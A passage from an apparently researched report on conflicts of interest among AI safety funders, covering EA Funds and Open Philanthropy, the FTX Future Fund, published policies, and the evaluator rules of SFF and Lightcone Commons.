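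When Jonas_ and SamDeere announced Bergal's appointment, they disclosed that she had accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. They wrote that they expected the benefits of the dual role to outweigh the downsides, without specifying either. In the same announcement, they wrote that one aim of the new appointments was to choose managers who didn't already control money elsewhere, for example as a programme officer at a large foundation.

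Bergal and Daniel both worked for Claire Zabel at Open Philanthropy. Zabel was also on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that EA Funds was part of. In that role she regularly met Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, to hear updates and give advice. She had also been on the four-person committee that appointed the new managers in 2021. Open Philanthropy paid a substantial part of the two funds' budgets in the year to August 2023, and all of EA Funds' operating costs.

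The overlap was useful to both organisations. Open Philanthropy got an inside view of a fund it supported, and the LTFF found valuable projects that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't come across. The chairs gained nothing financially, since Open Philanthropy employees did their EA Funds work as volunteers. Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its money, and most of the LTFF's funding came from elsewhere.

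Having an Open Philanthropy employee in charge made the LTFF less independent. This was a problem for applicants who might want a second opinion after Open Philanthropy had turned them down, and for donors who gave to the LTFF because they wanted a different judgement from Open Philanthropy's. According to EA Funds, Parikh had several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds considered necessary. Open Philanthropy could therefore influence decisions even when it wasn't trying to. A recusal rule would not have prevented this, because the managers were deferring to an organisation rather than favouring a friend.

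### The 2023 plan to separate the two organisations

In August 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced that they would separate further. Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested the changes earlier that year. Both organisations had become more interested in making EA Funds visibly independent after the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, shut down in 2022. They hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

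Daniel stepped down as chair at once, and Bergal planned to follow in October. Parikh would report to an Effective Ventures board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds also said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but that this was not a strong commitment. By the March 2024 payout report, Parikh was chairing the LTFF.

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with matching funds. Over six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to each of the two funds, up to $3.5 million per fund. The LTFF expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to about $360,000. Parikh thought the fund could spend $1 million a month well, so it would still be about $640,000 a month short.

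Under this arrangement other donors determined how much Open Philanthropy gave, though it still provided two-thirds of the matched money, which seems at odds with the goal of independence. Zabel explained that the aim was to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the funds and liked them. Open Philanthropy also refused to match gifts from very large funders, so that the LTFF wouldn't become dependent on another large funder. But it kept some influence, because it would match donations only if the funds continued to operate broadly as before.

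The LTFF had reached the $3.5 million limit by 21 December 2023, according to an update from EA Funds. Other donors had therefore given at least $1.75 million in under five months, more than twice what Parikh had expected for the whole six months.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the staff who administered the grants. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) describes two grants totalling $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. The announcement *EA Funds and CEA are merging* also mentions Open Philanthropy's operational funding, and promises that each fund's donations will remain separate from CEA's budget. Paying for administration gives a funder less say over individual grants than employing the chair. But if Open Philanthropy had stopped paying, EA Funds would have had to find the money elsewhere or cut the staff who processed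 every grant.

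## The FTX Future Fund and the rules proposed after its collapse

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months, and its closure helped persuade EA Funds and Open Philanthropy to separate. The fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two members of its small team were also trustees of Effective Ventures, a charity that received money from the fund. The fund also let more than 100 part-time grantmakers recommend grants from their own budgets, often to people they knew.

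### The fund and its money

*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fund on 28 February 2022. Its team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could manage up to $1 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, provided most of the FTX Foundation's money, and three of his colleagues also made major contributions. The fund's priorities included the safe development of AI, preventing biological catastrophes and supporting effective altruism.

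Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, was the Future Fund's chief executive. The rest of the team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill. The fund gave AI safety a second very large funder, but Beckstead told a reader that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that the two had very similar worldviews.

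By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. They came through three routes:

| Route | Who chose the projects | Grants | Amount | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | The fund's own team | 25 | $73M | 1 |
| Regranting | Outside individuals, subject to approval | 168 | $31M | 60 |
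| Open call | The team, from over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26M | 15 |

The team therefore controlled most of the money directly, but outsiders chose most of the AI grants.

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, they questioned the legitimacy of the business that had paid for their work and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. FTX, which owned shares in Anthropic, filed for bankruptcy the next day.

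### Two people on both sides of a grant

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed CEA, EA Funds and several other projects. In 2022 Beckstead sat on both boards and MacAskill sat on the British one. They had helped found the British charity more than a decade earlier.

The fund gave $13.9 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which listed Beckstead and MacAskill among its advisers. Together these grants made up about 22 percent of the money the fund had given by June. Longview's grant was staff-led, and CEA's must have been too, because it was too large to have come through either of the other routes. It isn't clear whether either man took part in the fund's decisions on these grants.

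Some people saw no serious conflict here, because Bankman-Fried knew whom he was appointing, and presumably trusted their judgement and wanted to support their organisations. If the fund's team owed anyone impartial advice, it was the donors, who could choose to do without it.

That deals with any complaint the donors might have had, but other people also depended on the fund. Grantees turned down jobs or hired staff because of its promises. The foundation's board consisted of the three colleagues who had contributed money, all senior figures at FTX or its sister trading firm, so nobody independent could ask whether the money was safe. One critic argued that a director with no ties to FTX might have made the foundation more cautious about what it promised. An ordinary nonprofit board might not have questioned the money's safety either, given how successful FTX looked at the time.

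### What the Charity Commission found

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's assets and how they had handled conflicts of interest, including their relationships with funders. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) doesn't name the two trustees connected with FTX, but it describes one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. These descriptions fit Beckstead and MacAskill.

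The Commission found that these double roles made it unclear whether the two were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity's governing document explained how to manage a conflict, but nobody had given trustees or staff formal training or guidance on how to recognise or report one. Until October 2022, seven months after the Future Fund began, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

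Even so, the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money, and no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) quoted this finding in its response.

The finding carries some weight because the Commission used its legal powers to obtain documents from the trustees and from third parties. The other trustees also almost certainly knew about the double roles, since the fund had announced its team publicly. But a charity that doesn't ask its trustees about conflicts will have fewer records of them for an investigator to find. The inquiry was also about the recipient, and a charity can properly accept a grant that the funder made for poor reasons. The Commission did not rule on how the Future Fund chose its grantees.

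After FTX failed, the charity's interests conflicted directly with those of FTX and its creditors. The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, and had to decide whether to return the money. The trustees without FTX ties set the money aside, excluded the two trustees with ties from discussions of the bankruptcy, and took independent legal advice. The charity eventually returned about $4.2 million under a settlement. The Commission approved of how quickly the trustees had acted, and reported that the charity strengthened its conflict of interest policies during the inquiry.

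### When recusal takes up most of the job

Beckstead and MacAskill stayed on as trustees for months after the collapse, although they could take part in fewer and fewer decisions. As *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* explains, the recusal covered many decisions not directly related to FTX, because the collapse had affected so much of the charity's work. Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023, saying he could no longer contribute as much as he wanted. According to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, MacAskill had planned to stay until the charity found new trustees, but he left when recruitment took too long.

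One commenter couldn't understand why Beckstead had taken more than nine months to resign. The charity was in the worst crisis of its history, and two members of its small boards had to recuse themselves from much of the business. In an earlier discussion, *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, someone had argued that the two were in effect already on leave, and that the charity was doing without them but missing the benefits of making their leave official.

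Recusal suits an occasional conflict, but when a conflict affects most of what a board discusses, the organisation needs a different trustee. There was still a case for waiting, because trustees with years of experience were hard to replace in the middle of an inquiry and the two could still vote on matters unrelated to FTX. *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* reports that two other trustees of the British charity, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, also stayed about a year longer than they wanted in order to see it through. Unlike the recused trustees, however, they could take part fully in the work.

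### Regranting: budgets for people with good networks

The Future Fund gave people it trusted budgets from which to recommend grants, hoping they would know of good projects its own staff would miss. It tested this regranting programme with about 20 people in February 2022 and expanded it in April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside more than $100 million in all. At least 50 others could recommend grants without a budget.

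A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. Their default was to approve. One regrantor came across a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant so that the student could work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. This regrantor did not know the student, but *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* also encouraged regrantors to look for easy opportunities to support people in their own networks.

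The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund's staff later supported a project the regrantor had started. This rewarded regrantors for finding promising projects, but also gave them a financial reason to praise those projects afterwards. A regrantor who had funded a friend would have both a personal and a financial interest in the friend's success.

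Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. The remaining grants, worth roughly $6 million, depended heavily on trusting the regrantor's judgement. An undisclosed friendship could have made the most difference to these grants, and the staff had little time to discover one themselves.

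Outsiders knew even less, because the fund published many of the grants but not the list of regrantors. They could not tell, for example, whether a grantee lived with the regrantor. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose policy was disputed, had often published the name of the manager behind a grant.

The fund promised to screen for conflicts, but neither its launch material nor its June update explains which relationships would block a grant. Wise quotes a much more specific rule from a grantmaking programme she doesn't name, which may or may not have been the Future Fund's. Under that rule, people could propose grants to "friends, coworkers, employees, and even yourself". The programme would look at these proposals more carefully but did not want a conflict to discourage anyone from suggesting a promising grant. The main conflict it considered insurmountable was a grant to a romantic partner.

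A programme that relied on personal networks would understandably allow grants to friends, because a regrantor may know a friend's work better than anyone at the fund does. Grants to oneself are harder to defend on those grounds, because a regrantor can apply for funding for their own project like everybody else and let someone else make the case for it.

Without detailed rules, some grantmakers worked out their own. One at first withdrew from any decision where they had even a small conflict, then decided that this wasted too much knowledge. After that, the grantmaker would always withdraw for romantic partners, nearly always for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends, and would otherwise only disclose the tie. They also tried not to become too friendly with grantees.

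Manifund, the platform that publishes the funder bulletin, later started a regranting programme modelled partly on the Future Fund's. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* says that regrantors write an explanation for every grant, and that Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. The written explanations let other people question the reasons for a grant and give regrantors a natural place to mention a friendship with the grantee. The programme has run for three years, and *Why self-fund your regranting* still presents wide networks as one of the regrantors' strengths.

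### Kaufman's request for published policies

In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, written three months after FTX's bankruptcy, Kaufman (2023) asked organisations in effective altruism to publish their existing rules. He thought this would be little burden to them and would help others. Other organisations could borrow from the rules, people who wanted to change the community's norms could see the current ones, and anyone worried about a particular case could check what should have happened. He disclosed that his wife was on GiveWell's board and worked for CEA, and that his own employer had received money from Open Philanthropy.

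Kaufman praised Animal Charity Evaluators, which had published its full policies. He found gaps at ten other organisations:

| Organisation | What Kaufman found in February 2023 | Response recorded in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Policy available on request | Posted its board and staff policies the same day |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | No public policy | Posted its policy on 10 March 2023 |
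| GiveWell | Public policy for board members and key people, none for other staff | Published its rules on workplace relationships by April 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Page on relationship disclosure, but no full policy | Published a summary by April 2024 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Mention of a written policy | None |
| Effective Ventures | Brief description in a US tax filing | None |
| EA Funds | References to a policy, with a beta version in a comment | None |
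| Giving What We Can | List of its main conflicts, but no policy | None |
| EA Foundation | Policy available on request | None |
| Founders Pledge | No public policy | None |

Four of the six that did not respond were Effective Ventures or projects within it. The Charity Commission had opened its inquiry less than two months earlier. That may have made them reluctant to publish anything about conflicts, but it also made the question more pressing.

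Readers questioned some of the policies that did appear. Kaufman wrote that Rethink Priorities' board policy seemed to cover only money, and that he couldn't tell from the staff policy when two colleagues who started dating would have to report it. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities replied that a separate policy covered this, requiring staff to disclose a relationship with anyone who had power over the organisation, such as someone at a grantmaker. Kaufman asked him to post that policy too, but the discussion contains no answer. A reader of Charity Entrepreneurship's policy asked how independent its board was, and wrote that all the board's members had founded charities with the organisation's help.

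Wildeford doubted that written policies mattered much. He expected most of the benefit to come from noticing conflicts and enforcing the rules, and thought an organisation could have a good policy that its staff neither understood nor followed. The Effective Ventures inquiry supports this view, since that charity had rules on conflicts but hadn't taught anyone to use them. However, outsiders can't check whether an organisation follows a policy they have never seen.

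Another commenter, Jason, wanted organisations to publish every policy of potential public interest unless they could explain why not. Nathan Young, a former civil servant, warned that freedom of information laws had created a huge amount of pointless work in government. Jason, who had a similar background, replied that posting a policy every few years would be much less work than answering requests for documents.

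### Wise's rules for a community of friends

Wise argued in July 2023 that publishing ordinary workplace policies would not be enough for grantmakers. Those policies deal with an employee who hires a brother's company or dates a colleague, but not with someone whose whole social circle sees them as a possible source of money for its members and their friends. She wanted special rules for everyone who makes grants, including volunteers and regrantors.

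Her proposals divide conflicts into tiers. Housemates and co-workers might count as moderate conflicts, and close relatives and current partners as high ones. Friends and housemates would have to disclose the tie but could still take part in the decision, which is closer to Habryka's 2020 draft than to the EA Funds beta policy.

Wise also suggested letting grantmakers withdraw by saying only that they had a conflict, and the organisation would agree not to ask what it was. People are more likely to admit to a relationship if they don't have to describe it, but nobody else can then check which tier it belongs in. To address this, she proposed that unsure grantmakers could discuss it privately with someone like a human resources officer.

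Her strictest proposal was that grantmakers should not ask out or date anyone they have given a grant to. She would allow an exception once some time had passed and one of them had changed roles, so that the grantmaker no longer had power over the grantee's funding. If a relationship began anyway, the organisation should tell the grantee that somebody else would decide on all their future applications. She wanted nobody to start or stay in a relationship because of how it might affect their chances of a grant.

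This rule mainly protects the applicant, unlike most conflict rules, which protect the funder's judgement. Recusal alone would not do that, because a grantee who turns down a grantmaker's advances may still fear losing the next grant. The rule would have been hard to apply to the Future Fund, which had more than 100 regrantors. The fund kept their names private, so an applicant might not have known that the person asking them out was one of them.

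Funders have taken up Wise's ideas unevenly. EA Funds' 2022 beta policy already let managers keep private what kind of relationship they had. Coefficient Giving's legal team does much of what she wanted from a human resources officer, but investigators must list their relationships and can't simply withdraw. No major AI safety funder appears to have published a ban on dating grantees.

### Whether a board seat calls for recusal

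Wise included seats on a grantee's board among the ties for funders to consider. One contributor to the discussion had once thought such a seat was a good reason for recusal, but changed their mind after hearing that grantmakers outside effective altruism often get board seats. On this view, a funder that gives a project a lot of money might reasonably want some control over it, as a shareholder would, and the project may welcome easy access to its funder. Excluding the grantmaker from decisions that the seat was meant to inform would therefore make little sense.

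Another contributor agreed, but only about seats that the funder had arranged, not ones that a grantmaker already held. Two large US foundations have different rules on this. The MacArthur Foundation bars staff from working on grants to organisations they are affiliated with, unless they took on the role at the foundation's written request. The Gates Foundation is more cautious, even about seats that are part of someone's job. It wants employees to avoid deciding for both sides, and if they can't withdraw from the grantee's decision, their manager at the foundation has to approve the final decisions on the grant.

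Beckstead and MacAskill would not have qualified for MacArthur's exception, because they were trustees of Effective Ventures long before the Future Fund existed. They served out of loyalty to a charity they had helped to build. Zabel came closer to qualifying, since she saw her seat on the charity's board partly as an aid to her work at Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had asked her in writing to join the board, MacArthur's rule would have let her investigate grants to the charity, but the Gates rule would still have required someone else to make one of the two decisions.

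The Gates approach seems better for large grants. It lets the funder keep its board seat and hear what the director knows, and it takes only a colleague's time. Coefficient Giving has since gone further and generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards.

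## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons: evaluators who may also apply

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets each of several evaluators direct a share of its money. An evaluator can fund a project without majority support but can't veto one, which limits what a single biased evaluator can do. But SFF looks for evaluators who know the field well, and some of them lead organisations that apply for the same money. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, uses the same method. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed that year, its managers chose Lightcone Commons to distribute most of the fund's remaining money.

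### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, where the "S" stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* lists Habryka among its five developers, along with Tallinn, SFF's main funder, who also holds shares in Anthropic. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The funders choose four to twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders.
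2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve of how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, so the ones a funder trusts most get more money to direct.
4. The software goes round the recommenders in turn. Each time, it takes $1,000 from a recommender's share and gives it to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, allowing for what the applicant has already received.
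5. The recommenders discuss the provisional results and revise their curves, and the software recalculates. The funders can still change the final amounts.

Lightcone Commons replaces the curves with a priority list. An evaluator might want to fund one project up to $100,000, then a second, and so on.

### A small example

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and equally trusts three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, so each directs $100,000. The three applicants are Atlas, Beacon and Compass, and Ana runs Atlas.

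Ana thinks Atlas is the best project and Compass the second best. Ben would first bring Compass up to $100,000 and then give to Atlas. Chloe would give everything to Beacon. If Ana is allowed to score Atlas, each project gets $100,000: Atlas from Ana, Compass from Ben, and Beacon from Chloe.

If the rules exclude Ana from Atlas, her money goes to Compass. She and Ben each give $50,000, which brings Compass to $100,000. Ben then switches to Atlas and gives it his remaining $50,000, while Ana gives the rest of hers to Compass.

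Now suppose that Ben runs Beacon, and that the rules bar him and Ana from evaluating their own projects. Ana ranks Beacon first and Ben ranks Atlas first.

| Case | Atlas (Ana's) | Beacon (Ben's in the last case) | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana scores her own project | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The rules exclude Ana from Atlas | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Ana and Ben favour each other's projects | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

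In the last case, Atlas gets as much as it did when Ana could score it, even though nobody has broken the rule. The numbers would be the same if Ana and Ben had no agreement and sincerely admired each other's work.

Ana also keeps some influence over her own grant when she is excluded. If she had put Beacon second instead of Compass, Ben would have had to pay for Compass on his own, and Atlas would have received nothing. So an excluded evaluator has a reason to support projects that people who favour her organisation would otherwise pay for.

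Adding evaluators reduces the power of each one but creates more pairs who could favour each other. Going from three equally weighted recommenders to twelve cuts the share of the money each one directs from a third to about 8 percent, and raises the number of pairs from three to 66.

### SFF's rules for conflicted evaluators

At the start of a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, the recommenders looked through the applications and declared their conflicts, and the group voted on those conflicts. A conflicted recommender could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not direct money to that applicant. SFF doesn't mention this rule in its short public description of the S-process.

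The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published a more specific rule for its speculation grants, quick grants that individuals called speculators approve between rounds. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 speculators with roughly $20 million between them. Applicants need one of these grants to be sure that the recommenders will consider them in the next main round.

A speculator's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how highly the recommenders value the grants the speculator approved. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. The recommenders judge it to be worth $33,000 relative to the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times that amount, so the speculator's budget gets $99,000 back and ends at $249,000.

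If a speculator is also a recommender, SFF excludes their scores when it values their own grants, so they can't increase their budget by scoring those grants highly. However, two speculators who are both recommenders can still score each other's grants, and five of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its list of speculators. The rule doesn't cover speculators who want to approve grants to their own employers, though SFF may have an internal rule about that.

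### Rounds in which evaluators' organisations received money

Habryka was a recommender in the 2021 round, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he runs, received a grant. Presumably he had to stay out of that decision. The group also excluded another recommender, who wrote often for LessWrong, Lightcone's forum, and had a close friend on its staff. He wasn't sure at first that this was necessary but later agreed, partly because Lightcone wanted to make life easier for a group that included him.

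He thought exclusion mattered less in the S-process than one might expect, because another recommender could fund the applicant. But he believed his own exclusion had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

The 2025 round had a Main Track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, for freedom and fairness, with three each. Two of the Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were the president and chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 depended on MIRI raising matching donations.

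Only $46,000 of MIRI's total came from the Main Track. The other $1,561,000, or 97 percent, came from the Freedom Track, where neither Soares nor Bourgon was a recommender. This split is consistent with the two having recused themselves and other people having funded MIRI instead, but it doesn't prove that they did, because SFF didn't publish who withdrew from which decisions.

Lightcone was recommended for $1,311,000 in the same round, nearly all of it from the Main Track. Habryka was not among the named recommenders. SFF reports its figures by track, not by person, so readers can't tell who supported Lightcone. Three of the twelve recommenders chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they had ties to a grantee.

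People could also trade favours across several rounds. Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman appear in both the 2025 list and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Experienced recommenders know the applicants and the software better, but someone who expects to apply next year has a reason to please people who may be recommenders again.

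### Lightcone Commons

In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka described SFF as risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it would allow. His alternative, Lightcone Commons, is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly.

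Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone charges another 3 percent. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whichever projects get the money, so the fee gives no direct reason to prefer one applicant over another. But it rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust and for recommending that funders spend more now.

Seven evaluators had agreed to take part in the first round when Habryka announced it. Five of them help to lead organisations that could seek money themselves:

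- Habryka runs Lightcone.
- Soares is MIRI's president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is its co-founder.
- Caleb Parikh heads the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), as well as the LTFF until it closed.
- Yafah Edelman is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI, a research group.

Habryka didn't include a conflict of interest policy in the launch post. He promised that Lightcone would not restrict which organisations evaluators could recommend and that no funder or evaluator could block another's grant. He wanted people with very different views to use the same platform. That is a good reason for Lightcone not to judge projects, but a rule against evaluators funding their own employers would apply equally to evaluators of every worldview.

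Lightcone also has some influence. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those funders bring. His staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One reader asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. There are thousands of applications to sort, so a low rating could easily mean that nobody reads a proposal carefully, although evaluators are free to ignore the stars.

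### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Parikh and the other LTFF managers decided in 2026 to stop running the fund. They considered their other work more valuable, and some of the grants Parikh liked best created legal risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Other funders had also started making many of the same kinds of grants. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs donors to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, under a new head, Lowe Lundin. Parikh thought that the LTFF's reputation belonged to particular people and that the new team should therefore earn its own under a different name.

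The managers then had to decide what to do with the remaining donations. They would oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest would pay for the Transformative AI Fund's first grants. Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, and Parikh planned to advise the new fund, so each portion went somewhere that one of the managers had a role.

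To avoid any perception of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived both of its fees on the LTFF's money. Habryka put the LTFF's contribution at about $2 million, so the waiver cost Lightcone about $60,000 and the evaluators about $40,000. Habryka's organisation therefore earned no fee from his and his colleagues' decision to choose it, and he and Parikh weren't paid for directing the LTFF's money as evaluators.

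The waiver did not change who had chosen Lightcone Commons. Parikh's announcement doesn't mention whether Habryka stayed out of that decision, or whether the managers considered other ways to distribute the money. A new platform also benefits from having a well-known fund in its first round, even if the fund pays no fee, because the platform looks more established and other funders have more people to share a project's cost with. Those funders do pay fees, although Lightcone reduces them for very large amounts.

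Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on other funders providing another $10 million. On Habryka's tentative list, those funders were offering about $14.3 million in total, or $12.3 million without the LTFF, so Lightcone didn't need the LTFF to meet Tallinn's condition. Without the ARM Fund's $2 million as well, the total would have been only about $10.3 million.

Parikh's job at the ARM Fund creates another overlap. When two funders on the platform want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. The LTFF and the ARM Fund had about $2 million each, so if both wanted a $100,000 project and nobody else did, each would pay $50,000. The LTFF's contributions could leave the ARM Fund more money for other projects. Both funds were trying to reduce risks from AI, so donors to the LTFF may not have minded, but someone who manages one fund and helps to direct the other has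 a reason to look for projects that both would support.

The waiver also does nothing about grants to the evaluators' own organisations. If an evaluator recommended $500,000 for Lightcone, the waived fees would be trivial by comparison. The *CLR Fund*, run by a research organisation called the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes no grants to the Center or its affiliated projects because of the conflict of interest. Lightcone could adopt the same rule and lose little, since a funder who likes its work can donate to it outside the platform.

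The managers had good reasons for their plan. People had donated to the LTFF because they trusted these managers, and using Lightcone Commons let the managers keep control of most of the money. They had the final say over the allocation, and Lightcone had imported most of the LTFF's applications where it had permission. Handing everything to a new team would have avoided Habryka's conflict, but it would also have replaced the people whose judgement donors had chosen.

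Having someone with no role in either destination approve the transfers would have been a better safeguard. EA Funds describes the closure as its own decision, so someone there may have given that approval. If so, naming that person would have reassured donors more than waiving $100,000 in fees.

### Public reasons on Manifund

Manifund's regrantors can fund a friend without persuading any other evaluator, but they have to post their reasons publicly. If two regrantors funded each other's projects, anyone could find both grants and compare the explanations.

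On Lightcone Commons, other funders and evaluators can normally see an evaluator's priority list, but the public can't. Written explanations are optional, and evaluators decide who may read them. Some may use pseudonyms. Privacy lets evaluators criticise an applicant more frankly than they might in public, which helps a funder choosing among 200 proposals. However, the applicant can't see or answer the criticism, even though competitors may be able to read it.

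Lightcone Commons also lets funders give individuals a budget for immediate grants, much as Manifund does. A funder can review each of these grants or let them go out unchecked. If a project that received one later wins money in a main round, the first part of that money refills the individual's budget. An early grant to a friend could therefore cost the grantor nothing in the end if other evaluators also liked the project.

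### Can funders recognise a favour?

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) defended the method after four rounds as an SFF recommender. He accepted that people could manipulate it to some extent but thought any attempt would be obvious. In his experience, SFF's recommenders cooperated to prevent manipulation and shut out anyone who attempted it. He was also, as he disclosed, an evaluator in the first round of Lightcone Commons, so he stood to earn fees if more funders joined.

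He may be right about crude manipulation, such as giving a serious competitor no value. Favouritism between colleagues is much harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant for years will often have sincere and detailed reasons to support them.

Funders can reduce an evaluator's weight if they suspect bias, but they may not have much time to look for it. Habryka recommended that a funder who didn't already trust any of the evaluators spend about 10 hours studying them. That may be enough to learn how someone thinks about AI risk, but probably not to learn who their friends and former colleagues are. A short list of each evaluator's jobs, board seats and close ties next to their rankings would make possible bias much easier to spot.

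The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track grantees after making a grant, so funders who want to know whether a recommender's favourites did well have to find out themselves.

The evaluators are short of time too. Zach, a recommender in SFF's 2026 round, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours and that many recommenders lacked experience or information about the applicants. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but still viewed SFF positively overall.

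This shortage of time favours applicants whom the evaluators already know. The recommender whom the group excluded from Lightcone in 2021 reported that evaluators relied on existing impressions because they had nothing better. He advised applicants to associate with insiders, but not so closely that it created a clear conflict. A recusal rule covers the closest relationships but doesn't remove the wider advantage of being familiar to evaluators.

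The S-process gives better protection against reviewers who want to harm a competitor. On an ordinary panel, one low score can get an application rejected. Under the S-process, a hostile recommender can withhold their own share but can't stop a colleague from funding the applicant. Low scores do have some direct effect, because in SFF's 2025 round an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's opinions allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, or about 10 percent.

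Recommenders can hurt an applicant's chances more by arguing against it than by giving it a low score. In 2021 several organisations lost support from some recommenders after others argued that the organisations were harmful, and many of them received no money. The objections may well have been right. But if a recommender leads an organisation that is competing for the money, the other recommenders should know that before they hear that person criticise a rival.

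Some funders outside AI safety have stricter rules about this. Project Catalyst's *Conflict of Interest*, which covers a grant programme that supports the Cardano blockchain, requires reviewers to withdraw from reviewing their own proposals and all others in the same category. The Science for Progress Initiative's *SfPI Conflict of Interest Policy* bars applicants from reviewing any proposal in that round. Either rule would prevent Ana from influencing Atlas's grant through her scores for Compass and Beacon.

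These rules would greatly limit whom SFF and Lightcone Commons could use as evaluators. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put AI's share of SFF's money at 86 percent, so a ban on reviewing one's own category would bar an AI applicant from evaluating most of the round. Lightcone Commons would lose five of its seven evaluators if all the organisations linked to them applied. Parikh argued that people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations often have a deeper understanding than full-time grantmakers, and these are also the people most likely to need grants.

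Applicants can also lose out when a funder takes conflicts seriously. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applicants, lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons it turned down some good ideas. The S-process can often avoid this because another evaluator may fund the project, as seems to have happened with MIRI in 2025. SFF could make this easier to verify by publishing which recommenders withdrew from each grant, using numbers instead of names for those who want to stay anonymous.

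## Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and AI company staff: donors who hold AI shares

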